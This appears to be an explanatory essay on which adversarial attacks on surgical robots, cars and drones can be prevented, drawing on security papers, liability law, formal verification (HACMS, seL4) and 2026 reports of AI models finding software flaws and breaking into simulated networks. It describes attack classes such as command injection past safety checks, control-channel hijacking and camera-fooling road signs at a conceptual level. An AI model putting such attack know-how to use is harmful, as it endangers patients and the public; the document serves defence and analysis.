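# Which attacks on robots and other cyber-physical systems can be prevented

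## Cyber-physical systems, adversarial failures and what "avoidable" means

A cyber-physical system, such as a robot, a car or a power plant, uses computers to sense and move physical things. Most of these systems depend on a network, and someone who gains access to the network or the computers can deliberately make the machine fail. Security researchers call this an adversarial failure. When a robot is hacked, they disagree about whether anyone could and should have prevented it. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some comes from the word "avoidable", which people often use without saying who could have avoided the failure.

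### The parts of a teleoperated robot

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance over a network. *To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, 2015) describes the Raven II, a teleoperated research robot for surgery that twelve universities were using at the time. It has two arms, each with seven axes of motion, from a shoulder joint to a grasper.

The surgeon works at a console, which sends the surgeon's movements to the robot as a stream of small messages called packets. The link that carries the packets is the control channel, and the console and the robot are its endpoints. On the robot's side, a single PC runs the control software, which repeats the same cycle 1,000 times a second. In each cycle the software converts the surgeon's movement into the robot's coordinates, calculates the joint angles that will put the tool in the right place, allows for the weight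 of the arm, and compares each joint's actual position with its target. A circuit board turns the result into signals for the motors. It also reads the encoders, sensors that measure how far each motor has turned, and the next cycle starts from those readings. Writing the signals and reading the encoders takes the board 125 microseconds, an eighth of the cycle. Video and touch information travel back over the network to the surgeon, who uses them to choose the next movement.

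There are two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop runs from the control software to the motors and encoders and back, all inside the robot. The outer loop also runs through the surgeon and the network, which may be poor. In a field trial in the Mojave Desert, the last stretch of the Raven II's control channel was a wireless link that depended on an unmanned aircraft. An attacker on the network can interfere only with the outer loop, but one inside the control software can change a motor signal after the robot has checked the surgeon's message, so no check on incoming messages will catch the change.

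### Safety, security, attacks and failures

Engineers use "safety" to mean protection against injury from a machine's own faults, and "security" to mean protection against people who want to do harm. *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, 2020) applies this distinction to surgery. A loose belt or worn gear that causes small errors in the robot arm's movements is a safety failure, while a break-in to the robot's computers is a security failure. On most office computers, a security failure would lead only to lost data or lost work. In a surgical robot it can also cause a safety failure, because the compromised computer controls a blade.

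An attacker can also cause what looks like an ordinary fault. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja give the example of an attacker who takes over a networked lightbulb near the operating table and subtly changes the lighting. The robot's image recognition then fails, which may harm the patient even though nobody has touched the robot or its network connection. Security researchers call this a stepping-stone attack, and the indirect route makes the attacker harder to trace.

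An attack also differs from a failure, because an attack is an attempt and a failure is a state of the machine. A robot that rejects a forged command has been attacked but has not failed. No manufacturer can stop strangers from sending forged packets to a machine on a public network, so a claim that failures are avoidable has to be about how the machine handles those packets.

### Six adversarial failures

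Ludvigsen and Nagaraja sorted the adversarial failures of surgical robots into six kinds, and kept the list in the revised version they published in a law journal (2022).

In instruction manipulation, the attacker covertly changes an instruction to get a different response from the machine. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, did this to a Raven II from inside its control system. Their attack detected a critical moment in the operation and then injected commands that got past the robot's safety checks, causing, for example, a sudden jump of the arm or an unwanted halt.

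Hijacking a robot, also called subversion of robotic control, means taking over or altering its control through its control channel. Bonaci and colleagues did this to a Raven II by sending packets over the network.

Reprogramming means changing the robot's software. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja knew of no practical case in a surgical robot, but hackers did it to a car in 2015, when they took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee on the road. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) traces the flaw to a missing signature check. A chip in the car accepted new software without proof of its source, and once reprogrammed it could send instructions to the steering and the brakes.

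Stealing trade secrets does not harm the patient. The attacker records a surgeon's control instructions over many operations and reconstructs the technique, perhaps to train a system that would replace the surgeon.

An attacker poisons the feedback loop by altering the camera picture or other readings on their way to the surgeon. If the picture shows the tool slightly to the left of where it is, a surgeon who corrects its position based on the picture will move it to the wrong place. Bonaci and colleagues expect this attack to be harder to carry out than tampering with commands, because the robot sends back so much data, but also harder to notice.

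The last kind is the software vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker cause one of the other failures. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in a closely parallel list for machine-learning systems. An attacker sends a corrupt input to an image-recognition program, and a bug in software the program relies on makes it misread the image.

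The list includes vulnerabilities, but a vulnerability is a weakness that can exist in a robot for years without any failure, so it belongs among the causes. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja also allow manipulation to start in any part of the system, so a command altered as it crosses the network fits both manipulation and subversion. Separating the two by where the attack happens is clearer, and "subversion" or "hijacking" can then refer only to what an attacker does through the control channel. Bonaci and colleagues use "hijacking" more narrowly, for cases in which the robot ignores the surgeon altogether.

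Security engineers also classify failures by the property that the attacker breaks. Siva Kumar and colleagues define three: confidentiality (only authorised parties can see something), integrity (only authorised parties can change it) and availability (authorised parties can get at it). For a control channel, integrity means that nobody has forged or altered a message. Availability has to include time, since a command to stop cutting is of little use if it arrives after the cut. On these definitions the six failures threaten different properties:

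| Failure | Integrity | Availability | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of instructions | Yes | If the robot halts | No |
| Subversion of robotic control | If the attacker forges or alters commands | If genuine commands come late, go missing or have no effect | No |
| Reprogramming | Yes | If the new software stops the robot | If the new software copies data out |
| Misappropriation of trade secrets | No | No | Yes |
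| Poisoning of the feedback loop | Yes | No | No |
| Software vulnerabilities | Depends on the flaw | Depends on the flaw | Depends on the flaw |

Ludvigsen (2024), in *Mutual Influences of Cybersecurity and Law*, likewise describes the theft of surgical technique as a loss of confidentiality. The subversion row matters most for the dispute about avoidability because it covers two different attacks. Delaying the surgeon's packets breaks availability and can make the arm slow and jerky, while getting the robot to obey forged packets breaks integrity and can let the attacker move the arm at will. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja put both under one heading, though they note that only the takeover gives the attacker this control. A defence that fully prevents forgery may still do nothing about delay.

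### Where the attacker stands

What an attacker can do depends heavily on their position in the network, and Bonaci and colleagues describe two. A network observer listens to the traffic between surgeon and robot and, after learning enough from it, may add false packets, while the surgeon and robot still communicate directly. A network intermediary sits between the endpoints, so every packet passes through the attacker's machine. The attacker can then read, alter, hold back or discard genuine packets, and add new ones.

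An attacker may also be inside an endpoint, either the console or the robot. Bonaci and colleagues set this case aside as less interesting because hospitals and field teams will probably closely monitor who gets near the equipment. They thought an attack was most likely on the wireless link next to the robot. That is reasonable for a robot in a desert tent, but physical access is only one way into a computer. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja point out that surgical robots also receive software updates over their network connections. An attacker could use a malicious update to compromise a robot without going near it.

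Finally, the attacker may change the robot's surroundings, as with the lightbulb. Neupane and colleagues report a case from 2020 in which researchers subtly altered a roadside speed-limit sign, and the camera system in Tesla cars misread it and sped the cars up by 50 miles per hour. The researchers did not break into any system. Siva Kumar and colleagues observe that attackers who use physical tricks of this kind need no special privileges and violate no rule of access, because anyone may put an object in front of a camera. An integrity check in the usual sense, which verifies that an authorised party sent the data, does not help here because the picture was genuine and came from the car's own camera.

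### What "avoidable" leaves open

A failure is avoidable if a named party can prevent it, against a stated attacker, with a defence available at the time. The claim "hijacking is avoidable" can therefore be tested only if the speaker specifies who is to prevent the hijacking, which attacker they face, which property they are protecting, and what resources they may use.

Several parties share the work of keeping a surgical robot secure. The manufacturer writes the control software, the hospital runs the local network, and a telephone company may own the rest of the line. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja count the encrypted connection, the local network and the operator's screen as accessories of the robot under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation. They think the operator or end user probably has to keep these up to date, depending on the contract. Who can prevent a failure therefore changes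 over time. Before a fix for a flaw exists, only the manufacturer can do much about it. Once the manufacturer has released the fix, a hospital that doesn't install it could have avoided any failure the flaw then causes. The argument from liability law that a manufacturer cannot prevent hijacking over a network it does not own applies only to the manufacturer, and the hospital or the telephone company may still have been able to prevent the attack.

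Ludvigsen and Nagaraja consider attacks by criminals, terrorists and activists, disgruntled employees, competing manufacturers and nation states. They read the regulation's requirement that software meet the "state of the art" as obliging a manufacturer to do what its industry knows about and can reasonably expect of it. They exclude attacks by nation states from that duty because of the states' immense power. This makes sense as a limit on legal duty, but it is a poor guide to what a defence can do. An authentication check, which tests whether a message comes from the party it claims to come from, rejects a forged packet whether a student or an intelligence agency sent it. The agency's advantage is that it has the resources to bypass the check, for instance by breaking into the console and sending commands that the robot cannot distinguish from genuine ones. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja also assume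 that employees and competitors would cause no injuries because they would not intend any. That is a guess about motives, and a technician with access to the console could cause injuries whatever the motive. For an engineer, it is more useful to describe attackers by their position and access than by categories such as "competitor" or "nation state".

The property matters because different defences protect different properties. Encryption alone can keep a surgeon's technique secret, but it doesn't stop an attacker from jamming the link to the robot. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja make a similar distinction among the regulation's requirements. They expect security measures to prevent manipulation and subversion, and they expect verification (testing that the robot works as its makers specified) to catch reprogramming and poisoned feedback.

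When people call an attack avoidable, the condition they most often leave out is that the defence must be practical. Disconnecting a robot from the network prevents hijacking over that network, but it also makes remote surgery impossible. Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021) observe in *Beyond Robustness*, a survey of systems with many robots, that engineers often achieve robustness through spare capacity, accurate predictive models and prior knowledge of the adversary, and that real conditions often rule these out. This objection applies most to defences that depend on predicting the attacker's behaviour, and much less to checks on who sent a packet. A surgical robot also has little computing time to spare, since any check inside the inner loop has to share a thousandth of a second with everything else. False alarms are another problem, because a robot that stops whenever it detects something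 odd will sometimes interrupt an operation that is going well.

A claim about hijacking that includes all four conditions might be that the manufacturer can prevent an attacker on the network, who has no access to either endpoint, from moving the arm with forged commands, while adding a delay too small for the surgeon to notice. This could be true even if the same manufacturer has no way to keep the link open against a jammer. A newspaper might report both the hijacking claim and the jamming claim as being about whether surgical robots can be hacked.

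### Preventing a failure and limiting its harm

Even a failure that nobody can prevent need not cause injury. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, by Thierauf and Scheutz, cites a 2021 scheme by Staley and Scheutz that classifies disturbances by whether they are transient or permanent, whether they have an impact, and whether they are predictable, detectable, avoidable and mitigable. The scheme treats the last two properties separately. A drone can avoid a predicted thunderstorm by flying around it. An underwater robot that briefly loses contact with its ship can neither avoid nor repair the loss, and may do best to wait or to keep moving until it leaves the area of poor reception. "Avoidable" has a narrower meaning here than in the dispute about hacking, because it covers only what the robot itself can do during a mission, not what a designer could have done years before. Separating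 it from "mitigable" is useful in both settings. A surgical robot that rejects a forged command prevents a failure, whereas one that holds its arm still when the link goes dead limits the harm from a failure that has already happened. The Raven II also limits harm if its power fails, using brakes on the first three axes of each arm to stop the tool from moving.

Thierauf and Scheutz's study of Sentry, an unmanned research submarine, suggests how much can depend on mitigation. They call failures of autonomous robots inevitable. They used two language models to classify reports on 445 dives, and settled the disagreements by hand. On 192 dives, or 43%, something departed from the plan, but only 24 of those dives were aborted. On the other 168, the submarine or its operators handled the problem, so about 95% of all dives achieved their main scientific goals.

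These figures show that a machine can fail often and still do its job, but they come from a setting with no attacker. The attack by Alemzadeh and colleagues was timed for the worst possible moment, unlike the bad weather and last-minute schedule changes that these figures include as "failures". A submarine that has lost its way can also often abandon the dive, while a robot arm inside a patient may have no safe position to stop in. If the attacker has also tampered with the camera picture, the surgeon cannot rely on it to guide the instrument out.

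## The view that adversarial failures cannot be avoided in general

Suppose a hacked surgical robot injures a patient in Denmark, and the patient sues the manufacturer. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja describe one defence the manufacturer could try. A Danish court may decide that a product is not defective if its danger is both known and unavoidable. A tobacco company won a case this way, because everyone concerned knew that cigarettes were dangerous and no smoker could avoid the danger. The robot's manufacturer could argue that adversarial failures are also unavoidable, because attackers keep finding new techniques and vulnerabilities. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja call this an argument of constant development.

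They doubt that the argument would win in court. The company would have to show that people knew of the danger in its particular robot, and the patient could reply that some adversarial failures are easier to prevent than others. The comparison with tobacco is also weak, because a cigarette harms the smoker when it works as intended, whereas a robot that obeys a stranger does not work as intended. The argument is harder to dismiss outside a courtroom.

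### Flaws in the defences themselves

A manufacturer can test a robot only against attacks that somebody has thought of, and every software update may introduce new flaws. The defences are software too, so they can have flaws as well. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of flaws that its Claude AI models have found in open-source software. Several are in wolfSSL, a library that many small devices use to encrypt and authenticate messages. One of its functions decrypted messages without checking the tag that reveals tampering. Another flaw would have let an attacker forge a certificate, the digital document that a machine uses to prove its identity. A manufacturer that chose the right kind of defence for its control channel, but built it with this library, could still have left the robot open to forged commands.

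These examples show that a defence can have a flaw its users don't know about. They give less support to the idea that attack techniques are always changing. The decryption flaw arose because the programmers left out a check that the design called for. About two-thirds of the dashboard's entries from CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, concern memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for it or uses memory it has already released. Programmers have known about such errors for decades.

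### One way in, many to close

A defender has to close every way into a robot, because an attacker needs only one. The attacker can also choose when to attack and can fail many times with few consequences. Even disconnecting a machine from the internet may not be enough. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, reached computers that had no internet connection.

AI may widen the gap between attackers and defenders. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the views of Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Chismon thinks that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. It makes sense that this would be true of robots, since an attacker loses very little if an AI agent crashes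 a stranger's computer, but no hospital would let an agent try out changes on a robot during an operation.

The asymmetry between attacker and defender has limits. Most routes into a system involve several steps, and the defender can close a route by blocking just one step. Many routes may also pass through a single point. For example, all forged commands have to reach the robot as messages, so one authentication check can stop them even if nobody foresaw how the attacker would make them. That check does not stop an attacker who is already inside the control software.

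### What Cohen and Rice proved

Two results from computer science seem to show that no defence can be complete. In 1984 Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is a virus, meaning a program that copies itself into other programs. If a perfect detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. The program would do nothing if the detector labelled it a virus, and spread if the detector labelled it harmless. The detector would be wrong either way, so no perfect detector can exist.

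Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general theorem in 1953. He showed that no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if that property concerns what the program does rather than how its code is written. The only exceptions are properties that every program has or that no program has.

No method can decide for every program whether it will ever send a robot's motors a command above the speed limit. The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no method can decide for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop. For any program M and input x, we can build a combined program that first runs M on x, with no connection to the motors, and then behaves exactly like a controller known to break the speed limit. The combined program breaks the limit if M stops, and never sends a command if M runs forever. A method that could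 always decide whether a program breaks the speed limit could therefore also decide whether M stops on x, which would contradict Turing's result.

Both results assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real robot's computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could check them all, but there are generally too many for this to be practical.

More importantly, the theorems rule out only a single method that gives the right answer about every program. Engineers rarely need one. They can use a method that sometimes returns "don't know" and refuse to install any software it cannot approve. They can also prove a property of one particular program, as the makers of formally verified software do, or write the program so that the property is easy to see. For example, if the controller's last step reduces any motor command that exceeds the speed limit, the output will stay within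 the limit whatever the earlier code does. This fails if an attacker can alter or bypass the last step, as Alemzadeh and colleagues did with the checks on the Raven II.

Cohen's proof also produces a different program for each detector to get wrong, rather than one virus that escapes them all. As in the argument of constant development, a detector's developer could add a special rule for the program that fooled it, and a programmer could then write another program to fool the improved version.

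### Accidents that nobody foresaw

Research on industrial accidents offers a different reason to expect failure. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have accidents because their parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads quickly to the next. The operators cannot understand what is happening while it happens. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which added to the confusion. An organisation cannot easily fix the problem by changing who makes decisions, because giving local staff more freedom to act loosens the coupling but makes the system more complex, while central control reduces the complexity but tightens the coupling.

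A teleoperated robot fits this description fairly well. A person has no time to intervene between control cycles, and the attack through a networked lightbulb uses the kind of interaction that designers tend to miss.

Other researchers noticed that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. These organisations train constantly, keep spare capacity and let local staff make decisions within a strong shared safety culture. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile this with Perrow's theory. They picture each layer of protection as a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes slowly move. The holes will eventually line up and cause an accident, but that could take far longer than anyone intends to run the system. In that case, they write, "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes".

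That reply is less comforting when there is an attacker. In an accident the holes line up by chance, but an attacker looks for a line through them and may be able to make a hole. The waiting time then depends on the attacker's skill and patience, and a long record without accidents is little evidence of how long it will be. The theory also holds that staff drift away from written procedures over time because shortcuts save effort and nothing goes wrong, and this part applies unchanged to attacks. A hospital that has postponed a robot's updates for years without trouble has drifted in this way, and it will find out only when somebody attacks.

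### AI systems that find software flaws

In 2026 the argument of constant development gained much new evidence, because AI systems became very good at finding flaws. On the academic benchmark CyberGym, language models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, where an earlier Claude model had found 22. It notes that 14 of the 22 were high-severity and that nobody had disclosed the severity of the 271, so the comparison is rough.

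The person using the model needs little skill. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience spent six hours with two free AI models and found a critical flaw in a website add-on with more than 40,000 users.

AI systems can also break into defended networks. In simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network in April 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. It had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. But a determined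 attacker can download an open-weight model and run it privately. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Repair has been much slower than discovery. Anthropic's dashboard shows how far the flaws its models had found in open-source software had got by 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
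| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Human review was the main bottleneck before that point. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms.

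Sources disagree about how much these numbers mean. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in the year to early November. Attackers had used two of the 442. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had ruled that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service were not vulnerabilities. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies that outsiders can measure only the work on open-source software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also have access to Anthropic's model, and the count omits whatever they find and quietly fix in their own products. Raw totals from AI tools do need heavy filtering, however. In a pilot on six open-source projects, GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw findings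 down to 99 checked reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

Slow repair matters more when other people are searching for the same flaws. VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates among Anthropic's findings rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and suspects that others are finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic has also seen more flaws being rediscovered. According to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months, so from January 2027 it will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw.

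An attacker may not need to search for a flaw from scratch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it involved, and who could have exploited it well before the public fix. A published fix also helps attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a tool built to turn fixes into attacks. AI can also write fixes, but *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research in which about half of the AI-written fixes failed.

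Up to early November 2026, defenders seemed to have gained more than attackers. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. But three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. AI had made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, but according to the agency, none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new, and the AI agents' tools gave attackers no new capabilities.

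Whether attackers or defenders gain in the long run probably depends on how quickly owners can repair their systems. AISI reports that its staff spent two weeks using AI models to search a test copy of their research platform, and that they found and fixed a setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Defenders who have the newest models and can act within weeks may be able to remove such flaws in the months before open-weight models become able to find them. This is harder for owners of robots and industrial plant, who often have to test an update and stop the machine before installing it. Anthropic's new policy allows extra time for hard-to-deploy software such as critical infrastructure. This is reasonable, but attackers may not wait, and if an owner takes a year to install a published fix, attackers have most of that year to learn from it.

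### From "some failure" to "this failure"

All this is good evidence that flaws will keep appearing, but somebody might still have been able to prevent a particular failure. The claim that some failure will always occur is about all of a robot's flaws over a long time. The patient in the Danish lawsuit suffered a single failure through one flaw, so the court has to ask whether somebody could have removed that flaw or blocked the attack that used it.

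Suppose, for example, that a robot has 100 flaws, and that each has a 2% chance of being exploited in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Yet the manufacturer could prevent the failures caused by any one of the flaws by removing it. If the manufacturer removes 80 of them, the chance of at least one failure falls to about 33%. A failure is still quite likely, but removing the flaws prevents most of the failures that would have happened.

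Faster attackers could also cancel the benefit of removing flaws. If AI raises the yearly chance that each flaw causes a failure from 2% to 10%, the 20 remaining flaws give an 88% chance of at least one failure, slightly higher than for the original robot with all 100 flaws at 2%. The example also unrealistically assumes that the flaws are independent. Many flaws share a cause, such as careless handling of memory, so an attacker with one good tool may be able to exploit a whole group of them. A manufacturer can also eliminate the whole group at once by removing the cause.

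The argument of constant development holds for some failures. An attack through a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a fix, may be unavoidable for the hospital, though the manufacturer might have prevented it years earlier with a better design. Some attacks on controllers trained from data may be unavoidable for everyone at present, because nobody has a complete defence against them. But a company that uses this argument has to show that its own failure was unavoidable. The NCSC's finding that recent AI-assisted attacks used only familiar weaknesses suggests that many companies could not show this.

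No manufacturer can honestly guarantee that a robot will withstand every attacker for as long as it is in use. Even if the robot in the example has only 20 flaws, each with the original 2% yearly chance of causing a failure, it has a 98% chance of failing at least once within ten years. A hospital that buys it should decide beforehand how the surgeon will finish an operation if the robot fails partway through, and keep the people and instruments needed nearby.

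## The view that whole classes of failure can be prevented

People who think adversarial failures are preventable usually accept that attackers will keep finding individual flaws, but they think engineers can remove the causes that many flaws share, and so build machines in which some kinds of flaw cannot occur. This would also remove flaws of those kinds that nobody has found yet, and make new techniques for exploiting them useless against the machine.

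### Memory errors in Android

In the programming languages C and C++, a program that has reserved memory for 100 numbers can write a 101st into whatever lies next to it. It can also use the memory after releasing it. Nothing automatically stops either error, and an attacker who can trigger one can sometimes overwrite part of the program's data and take control of it. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent these errors. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, rejects code that might use memory after releasing it and adds checks that stop the program if it tries to reach outside the reserved space.

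Since 2019 Google has favoured memory-safe languages for new code in Android, its operating system for phones, and has left most of the old code in place. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, and that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24%. In 2025 the share dropped below 20% for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The count is better evidence than the share, which could fall because other vulnerabilities became more common.

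Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also compares the rates of these flaws in Rust and in C and C++. Google has found one memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million. A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. If flaws occur at random, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the Rust rate is about 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. Part of the gap may be because people have had longer to search the older code.

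The one Rust flaw was in an image decoder, in a block of code marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware directly. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Google fixed the flaw before release. Attackers could not have exploited it anyway, because Android's memory allocator puts forbidden zones around large areas of memory, and a program crashes if it writes into one of these zones.

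Switching to Rust also seems to have saved Google time. Reviews of Rust changes took about 25% less time than reviews of C++ changes, and developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. This weakens the objection that safer software is too expensive, at least for new code.

Memory safety does not prevent other kinds of flaw. The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw* (2026) reports that Android's November 2026 update fixed 216 flaws, 23 of them critical. A programmer can forget to check who sent a command as easily in Rust as in C.

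### The HACMS drone and helicopter

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried to remove several kinds of flaw from flying machines at once. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme relied on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software has a particular property. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. Boeing then applied the tools to its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry up to two pilots.

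A red team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles at the start of the programme and again after each phase. They had all the source code and design documents, and spent six weeks on each of the early rounds. They had to attack remotely, because DARPA was most worried about attacks that could hit many vehicles at once. The programme also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

At the start, the red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves.

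The researchers spent the next 16 months replacing the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a language designed to produce memory-safe C, and proved that the whole system was memory-safe. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or not authenticated. Since a quadcopter that discarded every message would also meet that requirement, they proved that any valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually affect its motors. The proof does not cover messages that never arrive, for example because of jamming. The red team attacked again for six weeks and failed to break in.

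The second phase was more realistic, because most robots run some unverified software. The researchers added a camera program running on Linux, and used a small verified operating-system kernel called seL4 to separate it from the code that handled flight commands. They gave the red team full administrator rights on the Linux side. The red team destroyed the camera program during a flight, but could not get out of the Linux partition or affect the flight. The Little Bird had a similar design, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

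In the last phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a program that overrides the other software to keep the vehicle inside a set area. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor malware hidden in a new camera could take the Little Bird outside its area.

A red team's failure to find an attack in six weeks does not prove that none exists, and today's AI agents could search far more thoroughly than the red team did. But the same test had found serious flaws in the original vehicles, so it could detect them. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes a more public test in which DARPA invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, and reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

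The second phase showed that a break-in to one part of a robot need not spread to the rest. That result does not cover attacks that start inside the part that controls the motors, such as the attack on the Raven II by Alemzadeh and colleagues. Separating the camera software from the control software would not have stopped that attack.

### What a proof about a kernel guarantees

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It determines which memory each program may use and which programs may communicate, so an attacker who controls the kernel can remove any barrier between the camera software and the flight software. seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves as much as possible, including device drivers and file storage, to ordinary programs with fewer powers.

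Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, published what they believed was the first proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification says. The seL4 team later extended the proof, which now works as follows:

1. Engineers write a specification in formal logic that states what the kernel may do in response to each request.
2. They prove that everything the kernel's C code can do is something the specification allows.
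3. They prove that the specification itself has certain security properties. One is integrity, which means that no program can change data it has no permission to change.
4. The compiler might introduce errors, so a separate tool proves that the machine code behaves as the C code does.

Let B(x) be the set of all possible behaviours of x, and let S be the set of behaviours in which no program changes data without permission. The steps together establish that

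B(machine code) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(specification) ⊆ S.

Every behaviour of the machine code is therefore in S. Confidentiality needs a further proof, because it involves comparing different runs of the system to see whether one program's secrets affect what another program can observe. The seL4 team also proved a form of confidentiality.

A program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof, so users don't have to trust the people who wrote it. The proof covers every possible input, including those attackers haven't thought of yet, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. The proof rules out buffer overflows in the kernel, for example, because a kernel that could overwrite its own data would do things the specification doesn't allow.

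### Proofs about a model

The usual objection is that the proof is about a mathematical model of the machine, and a real machine may behave differently. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several conditions: the hardware must work as specified and must not have been tampered with, and the code that starts the kernel must be correct, as must a small amount of code written directly in the processor's instructions. Heiser, who helped create seL4, warns that the guarantees no longer hold if an attacker can make the hardware misbehave, for instance by accessing one part of memory so intensively that nearby data changes. The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, through which one program can work out another's secrets from how long operations take.

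The proofs cover only particular configurations of the kernel, all running on a single processor core. In March 2026 they did not yet cover the version of seL4 that limits how much processor time each program can use. Heiser expects that proof in 2027. This version would be useful in a robot because it can stop a compromised program from taking the processor time that the control loop needs. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who downloads seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel, and that a verified kernel does not by itself make a system secure. If a designer mistakenly gives the camera software permission to command the motors, the kernel will allow those commands.

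Engineers can use these limits to decide where to look for the remaining flaws. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. In 2011 researchers tested many C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. The bugs they found in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. They found none in its middle stages after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler they tested had bugs there.

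Much of what can go wrong with a robot is outside the scope of a proof about its kernel. An attacker can make the robot fail by altering a road sign, or the lighting above an operating table, without breaking any of the proof's assumptions.

### The cost of proof, and what AI changes

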